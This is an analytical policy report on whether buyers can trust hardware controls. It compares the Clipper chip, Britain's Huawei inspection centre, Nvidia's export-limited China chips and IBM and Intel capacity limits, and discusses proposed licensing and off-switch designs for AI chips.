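Later events suggest that companies objected out of distrust, not only because of the cost of hardware. In 1995 the government offered to let companies export software with 64-bit keys, instead of 40-bit ones, if approved organisations held copies of the keys. This removed the need for an expensive chip, but companies still objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that many businesses wanted a way to recover lost keys but wanted the government to have no role in deciding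 who could hold them. By the end of the decade the government had given up on the plan and relaxed its export rules.

Some opponents also suspected that Clipper would lead to a ban on other encryption. In the 1993 consultation, five industry organisations and 200 individuals wanted guarantees that it would not. NIST answered that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose such a law. *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, recounts that the group later obtained FBI documents showing that the bureau thought encryption of this type had to be compulsory. People who now fear that location checks will lead to kill switches make a similar argument.

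Price and weak demand would probably have kept Clipper phones rare even if everyone had trusted the government. Distrust mattered most among the few people who wanted to encrypt their calls, because they could do so without giving the government a key.

### Two uses of Clipper in August 2025

Nvidia and Yuyuan Tantian cited Clipper within a week of each other. Nvidia used it to argue that governments should not require built-in controls. It said the system was fundamentally flawed, created central weaknesses that an adversary could exploit, and made users less confident because the government had access.

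The history best supports the last of these. The second is also reasonable, since Blaze considered the growing database of keys a very attractive target, though he describes a danger rather than an actual theft. Nvidia's account of the flaws is misleading. Nvidia warned of "malicious parties" tampering with the system, but the flaw Blaze published threatened the government's access, not the secrecy of users' calls.

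Yuyuan Tantian treated Clipper as evidence of how the US government treats American products. It wrote that the government learned from Clipper's failure to handle encryption backdoors more quietly, and that Nvidia's denial should therefore reassure no one. It named no later backdoor of this kind, and Clipper's failure alone does not show that officials turned to secret methods.

Yuyuan Tantian could have said more about the months before April 1993. According to Walker, AT&T lent its first customers the DES devices and promised them something "better" in April, apparently because the government had already persuaded it to support the unannounced Clipper programme. An American company thus privately agreed to change a product in return for government orders. That makes a similar arrangement with a chipmaker easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that Nvidia made one.

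Both called Clipper a backdoor. Its purpose was public even though its algorithm was secret, so it was a disclosed control function. The table compares it with the two functions the CAC complained about.

| Feature of Clipper | Location checks | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|
| Access to content | No; they show which chip is where | No; it stops the work without revealing it |
| Open announcement | Yes, in the Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence | Only as proposals; Nvidia denies that its chips can do it |
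| Ready substitutes | Few for the most advanced chips | Equally few |

The difference in access to content matters because eavesdropping is hard to notice. Someone who obtained a Clipper chip's key could also decrypt old recordings of its calls, and the owner might never find out. A location check reveals far less. A shutdown could do more damage than either, but the owner would know at once, and other customers would soon hear of it. The seller therefore has a strong commercial reason not to use a kill switch outside a serious conflict, but little such reason not to eavesdrop secretly.

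The White House announced Clipper publicly, so foreign governments could avoid it. Buyers can also avoid chips with a location check that Congress or Nvidia has announced, but not the trackers that American officials reportedly hid in some shipments. China worried that the H20 might contain an unannounced function for disabling it remotely, and a public programme like Clipper provides little evidence about whether such a function exists.

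How buyers behave depends most on whether they have substitutes. A Clipper phone offered private American customers almost no advantage over AT&T's other models, so even slight distrust was enough reason not to buy one. Many AI companies benefit greatly from Nvidia's chips because the alternatives are slower or scarce. They may accept a location check they dislike, and some might even accept a kill switch if they thought it was unlikely enough to be used. Clipper's poor sales are a better guide to what would happen if another supplier offered equally good chips without the control.

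## Huawei equipment and Britain's inspection centre

British telecoms companies found it harder to do without Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment, than private callers in the 1990s had found it to do without a Clipper phone. In 2020 Huawei was still one of three major suppliers to the country's mobile access networks, which connect phones to the wider network, and one of two to the fixed networks that carry home broadband, according to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ.

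Someone who secretly controlled Huawei's network equipment might be able to read customers' traffic or shut down part of a network. The British government allowed the equipment but did not rely on the company's assurances. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where inspectors could examine its products and their source code. Nvidia is not known to have given any Chinese laboratory comparable access to the H20.

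### A laboratory that belonged to the seller

Huawei owned the centre and provided its budget and posts, while the NCSC directed its work. At the end of 2018 it had 38 staff, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). They needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services. New recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, usually for about six months. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

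The Oversight Board dates from 2014. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Its other members were officials, Huawei managers and representatives of the phone companies BT and Vodafone. According to the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say in a dispute. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff.

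The government paid the accountancy firm Ernst & Young to check every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. The auditors found no major problems, though they did not assess the quality of the technical work or whether the arrangement was sensible. Some of the minor lapses they found show how much the centre still depended on Huawei. For example, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that Huawei's letter giving the centre's director authority over money, hiring and purchasing expired in December 2020, before the company had issued a new one.

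The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the full details from Huawei while British networks protected themselves. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

### Matching the source code to the equipment

The centre wanted to compile Huawei's source code itself and check that the result was equivalent to the compiled software, or binary, used in British networks. This would confirm that it was inspecting the code those networks ran.

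It first tried this in 2011 and failed because Huawei had not sent all the code. A team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the parts for features that British companies had bought. Huawei promised in December 2016 to supply everything and finished doing so in 2017. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones, so the inspectors had worked from incomplete code for about six years. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything.

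Even with the full code, the centre could not reliably reproduce Huawei's binaries. Huawei compiled its software on machines cluttered with old files and used some outdated tools that could turn the same source code into different binaries. After much work, the centre and Huawei produced a repeatable build of one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British company could install that version because it needed other software that their networks did not have.

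| Year of work | Products evaluated | Matching code to equipment | The board's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product built repeatably | Only limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Tests of four products exposed wider faults in how Huawei built software | Only limited assurance; no material progress |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Only limited assurance; limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met the requirement | Specific faults fixed; no overall improvement in quality |

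By 2019 the centre could be confident that the software it had inspected was what was running in at least some British equipment. But Huawei made this possible through a special project for Britain rather than its normal way of building software, and the NCSC doubted that it would last. Britain's four mobile operators also used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse each separately. Huawei said they all belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC had seen no evidence of this, so the centre could not rely on checks done in other countries.

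A successful match shows that the inspectors have the right code but, as the board pointed out, it does not show whether that code is good.

### Hundreds of flaws and no reported backdoor

Much of Huawei's code was poor. In 2018 alone the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak encryption, and some could have let an attacker crash the equipment.

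The centre examined two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, as well as 304 partial copies. Each copy might need its own fix whenever someone discovered a flaw. Huawei had cut the complete copies to six in the newer software, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

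Huawei's own rules told programmers to avoid certain functions for copying data, because they can write past the end of the memory set aside for the data and give an attacker a way in. On one circuit board that handled messages from outside, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions still used the unsafe kind. Elsewhere, programmers had redefined a "safe" function to run the unsafe one, so anyone reading the rest of the code would see only the safe name. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought some developers might be deliberately hiding bad practice rather than fixing it.

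Another incident shows how hard it can be to judge intention from code. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and phone companies had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaws on time but, in doing so, added a command that turned off some of the equipment's other defences. The NCSC attributed this to Huawei's poor repair procedures, though a more suspicious inspector might have called the command a backdoor.

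In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects were the result of Chinese state interference. That judgement covered only the defects the centre had found, so it could not rule out a backdoor the centre had missed. In January 2020 the NCSC said that planting backdoors was not the easiest or most effective way for China to attack British telecoms (quoted in Express & Star, *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say*, 2020). The equipment already had many ordinary flaws that Chinese agencies or other attackers could have used, so a Chinese agency would have had little need to risk exposure by adding one of its own.

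The HCSEC Oversight Board became less confident as the findings accumulated. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), it advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". By 2018 it could give only "limited assurance" of this, and it repeated the phrase in its next two reports. It did not mean that British networks had become less safe. The board thought the centre's work helped phone companies protect themselves, and that it could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects so well. Its main worry was whether anyone could manage the risks of Huawei's future products.

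Huawei had rejected some of the centre's criticisms in 2016, but later accepted that its software engineering needed to change and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving it. The board welcomed the money but described it as a budget for "as yet unspecified activities", and a year later the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Huawei cyber vulnerabilities*, Huawei stressed that the 2019 report "again recognises the effectiveness of the HCSEC", which it did, though the centre had been effective largely at finding faults in Huawei's products.

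Huawei did make many of the repairs. One long-running concern was an old third-party operating system in which a single flaw could expose everything running on the same circuit board. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 52% of the affected boards in Britain, and another 23% had reached the end of their supported life.

The reports do not show whether Huawei's competitors wrote better software. The NCSC had no similar arrangement with any other supplier, so nobody published such reports on Ericsson or Nokia. A company may look worse than its rivals because it alone opened its code to inspectors.

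### American sanctions and the 2020 ban

These findings alone did not lead Britain to ban Huawei. In January 2020, after two reports of limited assurance, the government decided to bar "high-risk vendors" such as Huawei from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks but let them supply up to 35% of the access network. The NCSC still considered the risk of hidden malicious functions "manageable", partly because of the inspection centre.

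The United States had put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but Huawei could replace many American components with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. On 15 May 2020 the US government extended its sanctions to those chips. Factories anywhere in the world would now need an American licence to supply Huawei with chips of its own design if they used controlled American technology to make them. Nearly all advanced chip factories used such technology.

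The new rule also threatened the inspections. HCSEC was part of Huawei's British company, which was also on the Entity List, and the NCSC understood that Huawei could no longer send HCSEC the affected equipment, designs or binaries. Huawei and the NCSC solved this problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

The same solution would not work for Huawei's future equipment. Huawei could redesign its products around other companies' processors, but the NCSC doubted that it could do this safely, given its record in software. It could also try to make chips without American technology, but the NCSC thought this would normally take decades. Equipment built in a hurry with new and untested tools would be extremely hard to inspect, and the NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in it "may be impossible".

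On 14 July 2020 the UK government announced that phone companies could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and would have to remove what they already had by the end of 2027. Its announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020), gives the American sanctions as the reason. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also attributes the change mainly to the sanctions' effect on supply rather than to a new view of the equipment's security.

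The sanctions explain the ban on new purchases better than the removal of existing equipment. They had not altered the 5G equipment already in British networks, and the NCSC's revised strategy still covered it. Alan Woodward, a professor of cyber security quoted by the New Statesman, pointed out that the centre had already vetted this equipment. However, future sanctions might stop Huawei from maintaining it, which was one reason to remove it. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the decision as giving in to political pressure from the United States and many Conservative members of Parliament.

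The seven-year timetable reflected Britain's dependence on Huawei. The NCSC had considered removing all Huawei equipment from mobile and fixed networks, but thought that replacing so much of it quickly would be more dangerous than keeping it. The government expected to allow purchases of Huawei's fibre broadband equipment for up to two more years, because a ban would have left Nokia as the only major supplier. The change of policy would still cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years, according to Johnston (2020) in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*.

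Ed Brewster, a spokesperson for Huawei's British company, called the ban "bad news for anyone in the UK with a mobile phone", as Telecoms Tech News (2020) reported. He said it threatened to raise bills and put Britain in the "digital slow lane". The Chinese government accused Britain of politicising commercial and technological issues, according to WorldECR (2020). American companies would make much the same complaint if Chinese officials banned Nvidia's chips after finding no backdoor.

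Inspection continued after the ban. In 2022 the government sent legal notices to 35 telecoms companies to make the removal binding. The UK government's *Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* allowed companies to keep using Huawei equipment outside the ban only if it had been through a security evaluation.

### Why finding no backdoor was not enough

The centre found serious flaws, pressed Huawei to fix many of them and gave phone companies warnings they could act on. It also gave the government enough confidence to let those companies keep buying from Huawei for ten years. A buyer who wants to use a distrusted supplier's products could reasonably copy much of this arrangement if it can persuade the supplier to open its code to inspectors.

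But the centre inspected particular product versions, while Britain relied on Huawei for years of updates, repairs and spare parts. An update could introduce a new flaw or, if Huawei's intentions changed, a backdoor. Inspectors could examine each update, but their confidence in the next one depended on how carefully Huawei worked, and the evidence on that was poor.

Inspecting Huawei's equipment also could not protect Britain from a US government decision. The United States needed no backdoor to make that equipment a riskier purchase, just as it needed none to stop H20 sales to China in April 2025.

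Britain did not offer every Chinese company the same chance as Huawei. The NCSC advised that it could not mitigate the risks of equipment from ZTE, a competitor. Computer Weekly reported that the NCSC's letter cited Chinese laws that gave the state wide powers to compel companies. The NCSC also argued that managing the risk from one supplier depended partly on having equipment from others in the network. It therefore saw inspection as a way to manage the risk from only a limited amount of distrusted equipment.

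### Applying the British model to an AI chip

A Chinese version of the centre would have some advantages. HCSEC's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, but a Chinese team of that size could concentrate on the firmware and drivers of one Nvidia chip. If Nvidia supplied complete source code and repeatable builds from the start, the team could also avoid the problem that delayed the British inspectors for years.

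The circuits would be much harder to inspect, for the reasons that apply to any modern chip. Britain's experience partly supports that worry. The centre's inspectors had Huawei's cooperation and years of practice on its products, and the HCSEC Oversight Board considered them world-class. Yet when Huawei began replacing American components in 2019, the board warned that the centre would have to put more effort into hardware to reach the same level of confidence, and might therefore have to examine fewer products. The prospect of chips made with unfamiliar tools then helped persuade the NCSC that inspection might fail altogether.

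Time would be another difficulty. HCSEC took about six years to get from its first attempt at matching source code to its first repeatable build. Network equipment can stay in use long enough for such slow work to be worthwhile, but the United States offered China the H200 only about two years after Nvidia announced the H20. A thorough inspection of the H20 might finish after most buyers had lost interest in it.

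Nvidia would also have reasons to refuse. Inspectors cleared by the Chinese state would learn about flaws in its firmware, and some of the same code very probably runs on Hopper chips in other countries. If the inspectors followed the British practice of sometimes withholding details from the seller, Nvidia's other customers could remain exposed to a flaw that Chinese officials knew about. Nvidia could insist on being told about every flaw immediately, but it could not be sure that the inspectors had complied.

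Even if Nvidia agreed to show Chinese inspectors its chip designs, the US government might not allow it. American export controls cover technology as well as goods, so Nvidia could need a licence. Sanctions imposed by a third country disrupted Britain's inspections, whereas the government that could block China's would be the one Chinese officials suspect of wanting a backdoor.

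## Chips and computers sold with limits that buyers accepted

Between late 2022 and April 2025, Chinese customers legally bought about 1.7 million Nvidia chips, knowing when they ordered that the company had deliberately made them worse than its best ones. IBM's mainframe customers also knowingly buy machines with more processors than they have paid to use. Nvidia's 2021 graphics cards and some of Intel's server processors came with limits too, but cryptocurrency miners fought the limits on the graphics cards, and few customers seem to have paid to lift those on the Intel processors.

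### Nvidia's reduced chips for China

The American export rules of October 2022 covered chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. Fortune (2023) puts the threshold for link speed at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could therefore comply by slowing a chip's links while keeping its computing power.

The A800's links ran at 400 GB/s, down from 600 on the A100, The Express Tribune reported. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* describes its other main specifications as virtually unchanged. The H800's links were cut more, from the H100's 900 GB/s to 400, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Nvidia also reduced the H800's performance in FP64, a high-precision number format that matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI. The Congressional Research Service gives 600 GB/s as the original link speed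 for both chips, but that is the A100's figure.

In October 2023 BIS tightened its limits on computing power, so Nvidia reversed its approach with the H20, keeping the H100's link speed and cutting its computing power. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists the H20 at 296 trillion operations per second in FP8, an 8-bit format common in AI, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. According to Guru3D, the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second compared with 3.6.

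| Chip | Based on | Link speed | Computing power for AI | Estimated purchases in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | 400 GB/s, down 33% | About the same | 121,000 |
| H800 | H100 | 400 GB/s, down 56% | About the same | 116,000 |
| H20 | H100 | 900 GB/s, unchanged | Down 85% | 1.5 million |

The purchase estimates come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which used data from the research group Epoch AI. IFP separately estimated 1.46 million H20s. Chinese customers bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but by ChinaTalk's count the H20s supplied less than twice as much total computing power.

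DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Its engineers used pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different chips, and scheduled the work so that the chips could calculate while data was in transit. They avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the arithmetic of one layer and constantly exchange partial results. They also put eight fast network cards in each eight-chip server to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. The engineers could plan these changes because they knew the limit and didn't expect it to change.

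Buyers accepted little or no discount from Nvidia on the A800 and H800, which did nearly everything the original A100 and H100 did. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the A800 and the A100 both cost around $10,000 in 2023. A server with eight H800s sold for about $280,000, while an analyst put a similar H100 server at $270,000.

The H20 was cheaper, but whether it was a bargain depended on the work. Epoch AI estimates an average price of about $12,200 in 2024, against $28,200 for H100s and H200s. Since the H20 had 15% of the computing power, a buyer paid

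12,200 / 0.15 ≈ $81,000

for as much arithmetic as one H100 supplies, almost three times the normal price. A company training a model would find that very expensive. Running a finished model depends more on how fast the chip can read its memory, and on that measure the H20 cost less than half as much as the H100. ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for this purpose.

Competition also affected the price. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China hampered by U.S. sanctions* (Tom's Hardware), relaying a Reuters report, says that Huawei's Ascend 910B was about 10% faster than the H20 in AI work and that Nvidia had to cut the H20's price. H20 sales still grew by 50% a quarter, according to an analyst cited in *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China* (Tom's Hardware). One reason may be that Huawei could not make enough chips. Epoch AI cites reports of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs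 made in 2024, while about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally.

Some buyers got unrestricted chips illegally. ChinaTalk cites a CNAS estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 17,500 to 780,000. If most were H100s and H200s, as ChinaTalk assumes, they could do nearly as much arithmetic as the roughly one million H20s sold that year. The legal sales therefore show that buyers preferred a limited chip to the others they could readily get, but not that they were indifferent to the limit.

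Nvidia told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the permitted level, which would mean the limit was fixed. Nvidia has not published how it enforced any of the three limits, but DeepSeek would have had little reason to redesign its training around slow links if it could have sped them up. The H20's limit is very probably fixed as well, since the chip has fewer working cores than the H100.

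The US government set the speed limits on these chips and had no interest in helping their buyers. This mattered less than it might have because its later bans stopped new sales but left delivered chips running as before. In the earlier model of a buyer's decision, a fixed limit makes a chip less useful but does not raise the chance of a shutdown. Chinese companies had bought more than a million H20s knowing their limit by the time the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to ask about possible hidden functions.

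### IBM mainframes with processors switched off

A mainframe is a large, very reliable computer that banks and governments use for transactions and records. IBM often installs more processors in one than the customer has bought, and the machine's firmware keeps the extra ones switched off. IBM's *Capacity on Demand User's Guide* (2025) describes how this works on the z17, its mainframe of that year.

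Each machine has a three-digit capacity rating. On a z17, the first digit gives the speed of the general-purpose processors, from 4 for the slowest to 7 for full speed, and the last two give the number of processors. A machine rated 710 has ten processors running at full speed, and one rated 635 has 35 running at a reduced speed. A z17 rated 701 supplies 278 of IBM's units of processing capacity and one rated 710 supplies 2,253, so ten processors do about eight times the work of one.

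To raise the rating permanently, the customer orders a configuration record from IBM's website or a sales representative. An online order is usually ready to download in about three hours. The customer's staff install the record, and the firmware switches on the extra processors without stopping the machine. The machine then sends its new configuration to IBM, normally within 24 hours, and the customer cannot order another permanent upgrade until IBM has received it.

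Temporary upgrades suit customers whose workload varies. A bank that serves shops might need much more capacity in December than in February. With On/Off Capacity on Demand, it can up to double the capacity it has purchased. For example, a z17 rated 711 can go up to 726. The bank can order and install the upgrade record months ahead at no cost, and pays for each day it uses the extra processors.

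These upgrades expire. An On/Off record lasts 180 days unless the customer renews it, and if it is still active at midnight GMT on its last day, the machine automatically switches off the added processors. An emergency upgrade, for a customer that has lost another machine, lasts up to 90 days. When either upgrade ends, the mainframe returns to its permanent capacity and keeps working. The operating licences that Petrie proposed for AI chips pose a very different threat, because a chip would halt when its allowance ran out.

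In return for the restriction, IBM's customers avoid paying all year for the capacity they need only on their busiest day, and they can add capacity without waiting for an engineer to bring new hardware. They can also save on software, since some licence fees depend on the capacity of the whole machine. IBM also lets customers switch off processors they have already bought, and lower fees are a likely reason to do so. According to a presentation published by SHARE, an association of mainframe users, IBM charges less for "specialty engines" because customers may use these processors only for particular kinds of work.

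The customer signs contracts covering all this before IBM enables the upgrades, and some of the contracts allow IBM to monitor the machine. One offering lets a company move its purchased capacity between data centres, for instance when a hurricane is approaching. The company can run the same capacity at both sites for up to 24 hours during the move, so IBM wants to know that the company has then switched it off at the old site. IBM recommends that the machines report every configuration change automatically. A company that does not want automatic reporting can export the data itself and upload it once a month.

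IBM's arrangement includes an adjustable limit, an expiry date and regular reports to an American supplier, all of which would worry a Chinese buyer of AI chips. But IBM earns money from software, renewals and further upgrades only while the customer's machine is running. Customers can also buy the machine without the temporary upgrades, whereas foreign neoclouds must now install Fleet Intelligence.

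The number of customers who use these upgrades is not public. The best evidence that customers accept them is that IBM still sells them and lets customers carry existing agreements forward to new machines. But moving decades of software to another kind of computer is expensive, so some customers may put up with the terms because leaving would cost more. A customer who trusts IBM commercially might still worry that the US government could order the company to withhold upgrades.

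### Graphics cards that slowed down for miners

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of Nvidia's gaming cards. Miners earned coins by having their computers repeat a calculation as fast as possible, and a card's speed at this is called its hash rate. Nvidia decided to reduce the hash rate so that more cards would go to gamers.

Nvidia began limiting hash rates in February with the RTX 3060. That limit proved weak, as HEXUS noted when Nvidia announced another in May. The new limit applied to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and roughly halved their hash rate. In the company's announcement, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling said the boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate". Cards that customers had already bought would keep their full speed.

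The limit depended on both the card's firmware and its driver, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. The driver detected mining and slowed it down. The new firmware did not work with drivers older than version 466.71, which lacked this function, so miners could not avoid the limit by installing an old driver. This restriction was in place before the sale, so buyers could not protect themselves by refusing updates either.

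Nvidia could change this limit with new software, and it affected mining but not games. Gamers had little reason to object. They lost only the chance to mine in their spare time or sell the card to a miner later, and they stood to gain if miners stopped competing for the cards.

Nvidia did not announce a lower price for the limited versions. Wuebbling wrote only that the change should get more cards to gamers "at better prices", a hope about prices across the whole market. It is harder to establish whether shops charged less for limited cards than for unlimited ones, and scarcity would have distorted both prices.

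Miners had the opposite interest from gamers. Nvidia's interest was mixed, because it wanted miners to leave the gaming cards alone but also sold them a separate product. Sales specifically for mining brought in $150 million in the first quarter of 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021). The hash rate limiter was eventually defeated.

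### Intel's paid processor features

Intel sold licences to unlock dormant circuits in its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors through Intel On Demand, first called Software Defined Silicon. According to TechSpot, they include circuits for moving and compressing data, balancing work between processor cores and protecting sensitive programs.

Intel presented the programme as a way for customers to pay for features only when they needed them. The offer resembled IBM's, but Intel's customers don't seem to have liked it. TechRadar reports that they rejected paying for dormant silicon and that cloud companies refused fees for functions already built into the processors. This is a press explanation of the programme's commercial failure, and Intel has not published sales figures that would show how many customers paid.

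The programme now appears to be over. Intel archived its public software for On Demand on 10 November 2025, meaning that it has stopped developing the software. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that Intel's newer Xeon 6 processors lack the feature. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* notes that Intel made no formal announcement. Intel had tried something similar about 15 years earlier with a cheap desktop processor, the Pentium G6950.

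On Demand was disclosed and adjustable, and Intel wanted its customers to keep using their processors, but the scheme was still not popular. TechRadar reports that customers objected to the price because they felt they had already paid for the circuits. It does not mention a fear that Intel might switch something off.

Customers still bought Intel's processors but seem to have refused to pay extra for a licence. A company that never bought one could keep using the basic functions indefinitely. Intel's experience is therefore weak evidence that buyers reject limited hardware, and better evidence that they resent paying twice for it.

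### What went with acceptance

| Limit | Fixed or adjustable | Disclosed | Discounted | Who controlled it after the sale, and did they want the buyer to keep operating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | Fixed, according to Nvidia | Yes | Little or not at all | Nobody |
| H20 | Very probably fixed | Yes | Yes per chip, but not per unit of computing power | Nobody, if the limit was fixed |
| IBM mainframes | Adjustable | Yes | Yes, through lower charges for less capacity | IBM; yes |
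| Mining limiter | Adjustable | Yes | No discount announced | Nvidia; yes for gamers, no for miners using these cards |
| Intel On Demand | Adjustable | Yes | No clear discount | Intel; yes |

The sellers disclosed all of these limits, so disclosure cannot explain why buyers accepted some more readily than others. Disclosure may still be necessary for acceptance, though these cases cannot show whether it is. A buyer who discovered an unannounced limit would have reason to wonder what else the seller had left out.

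A discount helped in some cases and was unnecessary in others. Chinese companies paid full price for the H800 because it was close to the best chip in the world and they could not legally buy anything better. IBM's customers share in the savings from unused capacity. Intel's customers apparently saw no saving and could buy server processors from AMD instead.

The limits that buyers accepted, whether fixed or adjustable, all left them a guaranteed minimum. DeepSeek knew how fast its H800s would run for as long as they lasted. A bank whose temporary IBM upgrade expires still has the capacity it owns, and a gamer's card keeps its full speed in games. Miners were the clearest exception, because the limit on those cards took away the function they were buying them for, and they were the ones with a reason to break it.

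The effect of the controller's interests is harder to separate from other factors. IBM and Intel both profit when customers keep their machines running, yet only one of their schemes has lasted. Those interests may have reassured customers about a shutdown without making the price attractive. None of the four cases involves a limit that could be adjusted by someone who might want to stop the buyer's work altogether, which is what Chinese officials said they feared.

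Four chosen cases cannot establish what causes buyers to accept a limit. Most were included because a company managed to sell restricted hardware, and products that buyers refused are easier to overlook. The cases also differ in several ways at once. Chinese companies might have bought the H800 because its limit was fixed or because they had no better choice, and the purchases alone cannot show which. Finding out would require a market where similar buyers could choose between chips of equal speed and price, one with a fixed limit and the other with a limit that the seller could tighten later.

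## Designs meant to let buyers trust an enforceable limit

IBM's customers can accept a limit that IBM adjusts, partly because IBM earns more when their machines run. A Chinese buyer of AI chips worries mainly about the US government, which might want those chips to stop working. Since 2024, researchers have published several designs that could reassure such a buyer by technical means, such as splitting control among several key holders, publishing the mechanism, or guaranteeing that some functions will always work.

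Most of the designers started from governments' goals of enforcing export rules or limiting dangerous AI training. Their designs differ a good deal in how much they offer the buyer.

### Licences that someone must keep renewing

Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote the CNAS report that Yuyuan Tantian later cited as evidence of American plans. They described a security module that requires licences, which either the manufacturer or a regulator would renew. CNAS thought this would be useful if an owner had acquired a chip in breach of export rules or a user refused a legally required check.

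Because the module also requires current firmware, a wary buyer could no longer protect itself by declining updates. CNAS added that these features "need not be used immediately" once governments had mandated them, and that they would allow a rapid response to later events. Regulators would welcome that flexibility, but buyers would be getting a chip that works freely now and might need permission later.

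Petrie's offline licensing depends on two keys, the regulator's for licences and the manufacturer's for firmware. Petrie suggested requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group, so that one stolen key would not be enough to issue one. But whoever holds the manufacturer's key could still release firmware that accepts licences from a different regulator or halts the chip for some other reason. The buyer's main protection would be to refuse to install that firmware, though Petrie also wanted auditors independent of the manufacturer to review the design.

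Because the chips halt once their allowance runs out, a cautious buyer would want to save up licences in case regulators stopped issuing them. Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack, and suggests that regulators demand signed proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. A stockpile would protect an honest buyer in a political dispute, but it would also let a dishonest buyer ignore the regulator for longer.

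Petrie built on the CNAS report and on a 2024 report from RAND, an American research organisation. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes the RAND report as covering two mechanisms, offline licensing and the fixed set. A fixed set limits which chips can work together, so a buyer could build small clusters but not one large enough to train a leading model. If the manufacturer set the group once and nobody could change it, the buyer would need no renewals and would not have to fear a shutdown through this mechanism, but would have trouble replacing a broken chip.

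Petrie's later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, is harder for an owner to defeat. Each security block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in a chip the size of an H100. The authority's public key would be wired into the circuit, so nobody could change it after manufacture. A buyer would know which authority it depended on but could never switch to another. If someone destroyed every copy of the matching private key, all the chips would stop permanently. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places and a group of key holders who must act together.

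Each block produces a random number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so the owner cannot stockpile licences. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. Petrie suggests licences that last several days and, in an emergency, delivery by satellite link or courier, but a data centre would still need fresh licences after a power cut. Large clusters stop often. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, for example, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). Not every interruption involves switching a chip off, but a buyer would need the licensing authority to respond promptly at any hour.

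The blocks on a chip would also have to send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers to obtain their licences. Petrie acknowledges that this might worry operators of isolated data centres, because they could not easily tell random numbers from encrypted secrets.

### An open processor in a sealed box

Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple make the most ambitious proposal and give the most attention to the buyer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes placing each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Data and instructions for the chip would pass through this processor, which could check them against a set of rules. It could then sign a statement that, say, a training run had used less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model.

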